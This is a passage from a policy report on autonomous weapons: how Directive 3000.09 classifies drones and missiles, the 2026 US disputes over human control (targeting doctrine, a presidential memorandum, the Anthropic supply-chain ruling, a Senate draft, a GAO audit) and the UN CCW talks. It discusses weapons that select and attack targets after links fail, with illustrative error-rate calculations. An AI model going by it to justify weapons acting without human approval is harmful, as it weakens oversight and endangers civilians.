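| Drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck | That truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
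| Drone that searches an area for a model of tank | An area and a type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone wingman that fires only at approved tracks | An individual target or a specific group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone wingman that can hunt for a type of aircraft | An area and a type | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defence exemption applies |

The directive exempts the Reaper's laser-guided missile because an operator guides it, but still covers the aircraft, which is an armed vehicle under remote control. The aircraft is semi-autonomous because the crew selects every target.

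The directive explicitly classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous weapons, even those that find the target only after launch. Crews must use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on, so the classification depends partly on how people use the missile.

If a missile receives no updates for 20 seconds while its target flies at 250 metres per second, the target could be up to 5 kilometres from its last known position, and the seeker may have to search about 79 square kilometres. After 60 seconds without updates, the area grows to about 707 square kilometres, and another aircraft is more likely to be in it. The directive does not set a probability at which the missile would stop being semi-autonomous.

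The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that guide themselves to a target an operator has selected. The Lupynis, which flies itself for the last 500 metres towards an object its pilot has marked, clearly fits this definition, and the directive's 2012 version would have let it continue its attack if jamming cut the link to the pilot. If the pilot marks a truck and the tracker switches to a similar one, the drone attacks a target nobody selected. That counts as an unintended engagement, but the weapon remains semi-autonomous because the classification depends on what it is "intended" to engage.

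A drone that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the directive states that a model of tank is not a specific target group. The Harpy, which searches for radar signals, is also autonomous. So would be the quadcopters that reportedly searched part of the front near Bakhmut. The directive would allow the United States to develop such weapons, including ones that target people, if they passed the senior review.

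A drone that searches for targets is semi-autonomous if it only proposes a target and always waits for a person to select it. The classification of Ukraine's Hornet depends on which of the conflicting accounts of it is correct. If it can choose a truck without confirmation when its connection fails, it has an autonomous mode, even if it rarely uses that mode.

Horowitz imagines a later version of the US Air Force's drone wingmen that a commander could authorise to find and attack enemy bombers. The change might need only new software, but the directive would treat the upgraded drone as an autonomous weapon that had never been approved, so it would need senior review.

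Under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, a wingman drone that protects other drones might be allowed to select attacking aircraft as targets without senior review, provided an operator can supervise and stop it. The directive does not specify how far from the protected drones this defence may extend.

### When a group is specific enough

The 2012 version used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. Someone could have argued that all the enemy tanks in a valley were a specific group, or that no group was specific unless an operator had seen every tank.

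In 2023 the Department of Defense added a definition that describes a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new version of the directive because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The directive does not settle every case. If an operator watches ten tanks drive into a wood and sends a drone to attack them, the drone is semi-autonomous because the tanks are a particular formation. If another operator sends the same drone to the same wood because tanks often hide there, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, because this operator has selected a type of target and a place. The software may do the same thing both times, with only the operator's knowledge being different.

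If two more tanks join the first ten before the drone arrives, the definition does not make clear whether the operator has selected them too. It also leaves open how long a selection lasts, how far a formation can spread out before it stops being one group, and whether an operator must have detected every member. The limits on time and area reduce this uncertainty, since fewer other vehicles can join a group in two minutes than in two hours, but the directive leaves commanders and operators to set those limits.

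A drone that can find and attack tanks in a particular wood can also do so elsewhere. Its makers could call it semi-autonomous if they intended it only for attacking formations that someone had already found. The classification then depends on commanders obeying the rule against using it in other ways without specific approval.

### Criticism of the directive, and the replies

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic reviewed the 2023 version and called it inadequate, mainly because it contains no prohibitions. Human Rights Watch wants bans on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both after a review that officials can waive. Horowitz replies that a weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail its legal review. He also thinks it would be much harder to show that a weapon can lawfully attack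 individual people than that it can recognise ships or aircraft. That difficulty gives reviewers a reason to reject weapons that target people but, unlike a ban, leaves the decision to them.

The organisation also complains that nobody has explained what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The government replied in its 2018 paper that no single level suits every weapon. Phalanx and a drone that hunts soldiers do need different rules, but a standard this flexible makes it hard for outsiders to prove that anyone has broken it.

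Some of the dispute is about wording. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence", which Human Rights Watch and Scharre consider weaker. Human Rights Watch also objects to the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that the text was more accurate without it.

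The definition of an "unintended engagement" also changed, from force that resulted in damage to unintended people or objects to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that then hurts civilians. The official said the change was meant to broaden the term. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, so the new wording probably excludes less than Human Rights Watch fears.

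*Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) argues that critics misread the directive from the start. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, although the directive only added a review. Kahn reports that some Pentagon leaders also mistook the review for a barrier to autonomous weapons. She welcomes the new version because it explains when a review is necessary.

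A clearer procedure can also make approval easier to get, which the Arms Control Association thinks was the purpose of the revision. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision made a vague process usable without adding major limits. Human Rights Watch, however, credits it with one new constraint, the requirement to limit attacks by area as well as by time.

The review is hard to judge from its results. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or developers had avoided such weapons because they thought the directive banned them. Programmes may also have classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. When Human Rights Watch asked an official about reviews in January 2023,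 the official would not discuss individual weapons.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to send them an annual report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A law for the 2026 budget year also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

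## The American dispute of 2026 over human control

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and in 2026 a public dispute arose over what people must decide. The Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that describes AI starting actions by itself in the future, and President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The Pentagon also excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. A Senate committee drafted rules that would turn parts of the directive into law.

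A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, but the executive branch can rewrite its own policy. The table therefore lists statute and policy separately, and also shows what had changed in practice by early December 2026.

| Development | Law | Policy | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting doctrine, April | No change | Expects AI to start actions while people monitor it | No public evidence of attacks carried out this way |
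| Presidential memorandum, 5 June | No change to any statute | Orders an update of Directive 3000.09 and faster use of AI | No published update of the directive |
| Senate committee draft, 10 June | Would put the senior review and the human-judgment standard into statute | Would add duties to keep records and report incidents | None while it remains a draft |
| Anthropic ruling, 25 September | Lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for limits built into its product | No new rule on autonomous weapons | Contractors must keep Claude, Anthropic's AI model, out of Pentagon work where their contracts apply the ban |
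| Autonomous Warfare Command, announced 30 September | Needs authorisation from Congress | Puts scattered drone programmes under one headquarters | A planning team is at work |
| Audit of AI projects, 14 October | No change | Two recommendations, which the Pentagon accepted | Neither carried out by 22 October |

### The targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the American armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Most of what outsiders know about the revision comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg News report, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished.

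A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" because "a human initiates actions", and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The drafters use "human in the loop" in an unusual way, basing it on who starts an action rather than who approves the attack. When software proposes a target and waits for an officer to approve the strike, a human is in the loop in the usual sense, even though the software started the process.

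The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" which call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. An appendix on the history of automated targeting adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

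Another new part covers the reduction of civilian harm. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the doctrine reflects lessons from the war with Iran, and a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multiyear review. Several targeting specialists hope that more AI would help prevent such errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such software would check a person's choice against separate evidence, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked.

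### Whether the doctrine fits the Pentagon's promise

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The doctrine and this promise can both be accurate for now, because the chapter describes the future and the official was describing current technology. Whether they remain compatible depends on which actions the AI starts. Software could turn a camera towards a suspicious vehicle, send a drone to follow it, or add it to a list of proposed targets without breaking the promise, as long as a person still picks the target and approves the attack. But if software launches a missile and a person can only stop it, the human is on the loop and the promise is broken.

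The promise is also hard to test. The official did not define "critical operational decisions", which is about as vague as the British phrase "critical decisions". The term "AI technologies" must also exclude older automatic weapons, because the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system can already fire without a person approving each shot.

The difference between approving and monitoring grows when people run short of time. In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would be wrong. People catch 80 per cent of the wrong attacks they check and never stop a justified one. Attacks that nobody checks in time are blocked if they need approval but go ahead if a person is only monitoring.

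| Share of attacks checked in time | Wrong attacks with approval | Wrong attacks with monitoring | Justified attacks with approval | Justified attacks with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 882 | 980 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 490 | 980 |

Monitoring adds two wrong attacks and 98 justified ones at the slower pace, and ten wrong attacks and 490 justified ones at the faster pace. Nobody has checked the added attacks, so one in 50 is always wrong, which is the software's own error rate. A commander who chooses monitoring to fight faster therefore relies more on the software and less on the person watching it.

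The doctrine does not by itself authorise any weapon, and the review rules in Directive 3000.09 still apply. The new chapter matters more as a guide to what the armed forces will ask engineers to build and will train people to use.

### The order to update Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon kept the first version for more than ten years, so annual reviews could make the rules change much faster.

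The order specifies little about the new directive beyond consistency with the rest of the memorandum and "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It sets no minimum level of human control over an attack, though the memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. The text supports that reading, since Trump orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" and to supply the most advanced models "without delay". The memorandum also replaces the Biden administration's policy on the subject, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as an outdated burden on adoption.

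The 90 days ended on 3 September. A news search on 4 December 2026 found no updated directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. The 2023 version is the latest known, and it is not publicly known whether the update will restore the 2012 rule on lost communications.

The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either once an enemy has jammed a drone's link. If the Pentagon applied the definition strictly, a drone that kept looking for targets after losing its link would fail it. But the memorandum requires only that systems be "designed to be" controllable, so officials could decide that a drone meets this standard if its operator can control it while the link works.

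The update could also settle some disputes about terms. In July, Just Security published an argument that the directive's definitions should be updated but not completely rewritten. The memorandum allows either option.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first company to deploy a leading AI model on classified government networks. The company and the Pentagon then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon asked in January 2026 for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

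Anthropic's argument about weapons is mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that today's most advanced AI systems are not dependable enough for weapons. Bloomberg reported in June that the company also wanted people to make the final decision to use force. Amodei accepted that the military, not a private company, must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

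The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country fights. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that the military needs full access to any model that is part of its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". On this view, a supplier that sets its own conditions could leave a commander unsure whether a tool will work when needed.

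"All lawful purposes" is a loose limit, because American policy permits autonomous weapons after a review and the Pentagon can change that policy. Anthropic's exception would have restricted the military more than the directive does, but it is unclear in some cases. A drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck under jamming is semi-autonomous in Pentagon policy, yet nobody can stop it after the link fails. If the company and the Pentagon disagreed about such a case in wartime, the "high-level" exception would become an operational question.

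If the Pentagon's June statement is accurate, its AI was not selecting or striking targets autonomously, so Anthropic's condition forbade something the Pentagon was not doing. The condition still mattered because the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of autonomous targeting, and its targeting doctrine shows why it might want to use it.

### Two courts and two statutes

Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company's models a "significant supply chain risk". His chief information officer ordered staff to remove them from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. NDTV Profit notes that the label has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries.

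Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily sided with the company in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The court set the designation aside on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and the court found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

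The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, upholding the ban by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in military supply during a war.

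National Law Review sets out the majority's reasoning. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In his view, the law requires no bad motive because it concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow check of each system that used Claude. It rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements, because the department had worked with the company through years of such statements and acted only when the two could not agree on contract terms.

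Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label as a supply risk any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. National Law Review shares part of her concern, noting that a software company able to cut off a nonpaying customer or send out updates might also count as a risk.

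The appeals court's ruling affects who can impose limits on military AI, but it does not decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough for them. A company can still decline to sell to the Pentagon, but one that builds restrictions into its product now also risks exclusion from other contractors' Pentagon work. Trump's June memorandum applies a similar principle to every supplier. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although waivers of up to a year are available.

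Other companies have already partly filled the gap. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a small number for a forecast.

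### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase taken from the directive, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

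The draft is more specific than the directive about what such judgment needs. It would require weapons to

- let human operators supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also put the directive's senior review into statute, so a future defence secretary could not abolish it by rewriting an internal order. It would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not extend that ban to choosing nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

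Records of target selection could show investigators whether software or a person chose a target, which remains unknown in several cases from Libya and Ukraine. A single-use drone would have to transmit its records before it exploded, and jamming could prevent this.

Jamming also raises the question of whether the required way to intervene must work until impact or only has to exist, which the summary of the draft does not settle. If it only has to exist, almost any drone with a radio would comply. If it must work until impact, the rule would exclude many drones with terminal guidance, as well as homing missiles that nobody can recall. The directive's 2012 rule avoided the problem because it limited the choice of targets after a lost link and did not require the operator to keep control.

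DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, would check that the systems perform as expected against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress imposed the testing duty and accepted the cut, the office would have more work and fewer people to do it.

The provisions largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into its own text, so they have some support in both parties. They were still a committee proposal when the Arms Control Association reported on them in its July/August issue. They can become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Members can remove or weaken a provision at each stage.

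### What auditors found in ten AI projects

Rules about human control depend on people who test the systems, train operators and watch for errors after the systems enter service. GAO, the congressional audit office, examined this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It asked ten parts of the Pentagon, such as military services and defence agencies, about one selected AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions, so not all were weapons.

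The auditors compared the projects with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, from a 2021 memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the department had signalled that people should implement them, but that the memo is not a formal instruction.

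Most of the ten respondents reported taking at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some of their projects were at an early stage. Six had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Such monitoring could show, for example, that the error rate of a target-recognition system had changed after an enemy began using new camouflage.

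Four respondents gave a worrying answer about their projects' requirements, though accounts of it differ. KJZZ reports that the requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could suggest a conflict with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that no requirements matched the tenets, which could mean that the project documents do not mention them. A project might still have good testing under other rules, so the answer does not prove that the four systems are unsafe.

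The six projects with identified risks may also be better run than the other four, because nearly any new military system carries risks and a team that has found none may not have looked hard enough.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the ten projects were under 3 per cent of the total, and the auditors selected them. Even in a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. Officials were also answering about their own projects.

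The findings about staffing and unfinished work are firmer because they do not rely on a sample. In February, the office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks (45 per cent) in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the office's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. During that period, four parts of the Pentagon had problems that they thought more cooperation could have eased.

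GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with defined duties and regular meetings, and that it address the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. But officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its makers intend.

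The auditors' findings bear on whether human approval of an attack would be a useful check, though the auditors did not examine whether people approve individual attacks. Operators need to know when a target-recognition system tends to fail, and somebody has to collect that information and teach it to them.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would bring the military's separate drone efforts under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The command should reach "initial operational capability", meaning it can begin some of its work, by 1 October 2027.

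Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, runs the planning team, called Project Agincourt. By 31 December 2026 the team must consult Congress about powers to buy equipment and to act in some ways like a military service. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The Pentagon has also asked the team to direct the services on career fields for robotics. This could address one weakness in the staffing of Patriot, whose operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

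According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange", that is, to destroy expensive enemy equipment with cheaper drones. The published wording does not specify who approves an attack. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command's weapons as it does to those of the existing services.

Large drone fleets could still create pressure to reduce human approval. In an invented example where one operator can properly supervise four drones, keeping 10,000 drones in the air would take 2,500 operators at a time, or 7,500 over three shifts a day. To need fewer operators, planners would have to fly fewer drones at once, give each operator more of them, or let software make more of the decisions. A command that buys the drones, trains the crews and writes their procedures would be well placed to choose between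 these options, and it would also have a strong interest in fielding many drones.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's June draft included a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems, with responsibility for training, doctrine and operations. West and his deputy were still preparing for the possibility that Congress would not act, which suggests it had not yet enacted that part of the draft. They wrote that if Congress did not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

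## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

American policy binds only American forces. Governments that want limits for every army have spent more than a decade discussing them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of rules for them, which diplomats call the "elements". In November the member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty and gave the experts two more years.

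### A treaty that runs on consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a binding agreement on autonomous weapons would probably become another protocol. Members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support.

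In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for stopping a majority from opening negotiations at the December 2021 Review Conference, a meeting that the members hold every five years. A United States proposal for two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The conference settled on ten days of talks to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

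In 2023 the members asked the expert group to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty and those that rejected one work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the final day, 4 September 2026, he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and the group adopted its report that night.

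The text kept changing until the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated the day before. The following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

### Which weapons the elements cover

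Paragraph 25 of the report describes what the UN calls a lethal autonomous weapons system. In 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without a person intervening in those tasks. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes a long argument that September over the word "identify". By December the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group (GGE on LAWS), read "identify, select, and engage a target".

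Adding "identify" to "select and engage" can narrow the definition. If an operator identifies ten vehicles as enemy tanks and leaves the weapon to pick one, the weapon selects and engages a target but arguably does not identify it.

In den Bosch explained on the last day how the group had understood paragraph 25. According to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. The group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted it. The Pentagon's directive depends partly on what a weapon is "intended" to do, so a drone that is able to hunt for tanks may still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, but it is an autonomous weapon on the chair's reading.

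The two definitions are closer on groups of targets. The chair said a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A category from which the weapon chooses individual objects does not count. "Any tank of this model" is therefore too broad for both definitions.

### What human control has to include

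Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they disagree about what it involves. On a strict view, a person has to control the weapon while it selects and attacks each target, while on a looser view, a person can control it beforehand by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

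The elements require human judgment and control so that attacks comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. The chair told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that the elements also specify how people exercise this control and set out measures to support it. The group had already agreed on some such measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) summarises the group's conclusion that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, which includes the area in which the weapon may attack.

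These limits reduce what the people who launch the weapon have to foresee. A time limit, for example, can prevent mistakes without any improvement in the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone searches a road that 60 civilian trucks use every hour, and its software mistakes one civilian truck in 50 for a military one. If the drone finds no real target first and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian truck is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, in a 30-minute search and 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent, in a three-minute search.

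The draft of July 2026 would have helped commanders make such calculations. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes provisions for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for adequate predictability and reliability when a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

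Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The adopted text omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. It still restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the chair, it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That duty is useful but weaker than a duty of reliability, since a commander may understand that a drone is unreliable, for example that it misidentifies one truck in 50.

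It is less clear how long a person must be able to intervene. Turkey, whose companies make the Kargu-2 and the Kızılelma, put a permissive reading on record before the group adopted the report by consensus. Turkey understood paragraph 36(d), part of the provision on human control, to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and gave self-protection and navigation as examples. It added that the references to control do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, an operator does not have to remain able to stop a drone right up to impact.

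The ICRC wanted two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces, armed groups or criminals could acquire them.

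The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, and it regains its protection when they get off. A tank remains a military object, so a weapon that searches for tanks is less likely to strike something whose status has changed. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

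### A drone that loses its link after a person has chosen the target

Existing humanitarian law already applies, whether or not states adopt the elements. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined this protocol, but much of it reflects customary law that binds them anyway.

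These rules require people to make certain judgments but not to approve each attack. The last point at which a person has enough information to make those judgments differs greatly from one weapon to another.

Suppose an operator marks an army truck, the link fails, and the drone completes the attack by itself 17 seconds later. If the drone can only follow an object that an operator has marked, it falls outside paragraph 25, because a person identified and selected the truck. If it can also find trucks by itself, then under the chair's test of capability the paragraph appears to cover it, even if nobody used that feature. A government could answer that its operator had determined the target, and the chair's explanation does not fully settle this case.

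Under humanitarian law, the operator has to verify that the truck is a military target and consider the risk to civilians before losing the link. That assessment has to cover the time when nobody can cancel the attack. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 280 metres in 17 seconds. If the software takes over when the drone is 2 kilometres from the truck and needs 67 seconds to reach it, the truck covers about 1.1 kilometres. The operator needs to know what is along that stretch of road. An attack on an empty road can be lawful even though nobody can recall the drone, but the same attack may be unlawful if the road enters a crowded market after 200 metres.

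The duty to cancel has little effect in those final seconds, because the operator no longer receives the information that would show a need to cancel. The check before the link fails therefore matters more, and operators have a good legal reason to hand over control as late as possible.

### A drone that searches an area alone

Paragraph 25 clearly covers a drone that searches a stretch of road and attacks the first military truck its software recognises. People have chosen the type of target and the area to search, but the software selects the specific truck to attack.

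A commander might still use this drone lawfully in some places. If reconnaissance shows that only military vehicles use a closed road, the commander can assess the likely targets and the risk to civilians before launch. If civilian trucks also use the road, the commander has to rely on the software to tell them from military vehicles, and on a forecast of who will be nearby. The law does not set an acceptable error rate, but a commander who knows that the chance of hitting a civilian truck is 45 per cent would struggle to show that the attack distinguishes between military and civilian objects.

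Using a drone that searches alone may also violate the legal requirement to take feasible precautions if a drone with a working video link could do the same job, because a person could have checked the target. Heavy jamming can make that check impossible, which gives the army an argument for using the autonomous drone. But jamming does not excuse an attack that the commander cannot direct at a military target.

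The ICRC's proposed rules would probably still allow a weapon like the Harpy to search for military radars, but they would not allow a drone to search for soldiers. Whether a weapon could search for trucks would depend on the type of truck, since an army may use purpose-built military trucks or borrow civilian ones, which are military objectives only because of how they are used.

### What outsiders could verify

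An investigator who examines a captured drone may be able to show that it can find and select targets. This is relevant evidence if autonomous weapons are defined by capability, and it avoids arguments about what the manufacturer intended. However, engineers can add or remove the ability with a software update, so inspecting one drone does not establish what the rest of the fleet can do.

Verifying whether people used the drone lawfully is much harder. The investigator needs to know who identified the target, which area and time limits the crew set, and what they knew about civilians. For the marked truck, a recording of the video link could show the operator choosing it and what was visible nearby. For the drone that searched alone, the crew may have received no video, so the best evidence would be its mission settings and the intelligence behind them. In both cases, the state under suspicion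 normally holds the records. Wreckage may survive, but as in Libya and Ukraine, it seldom shows whether a person approved the attack.

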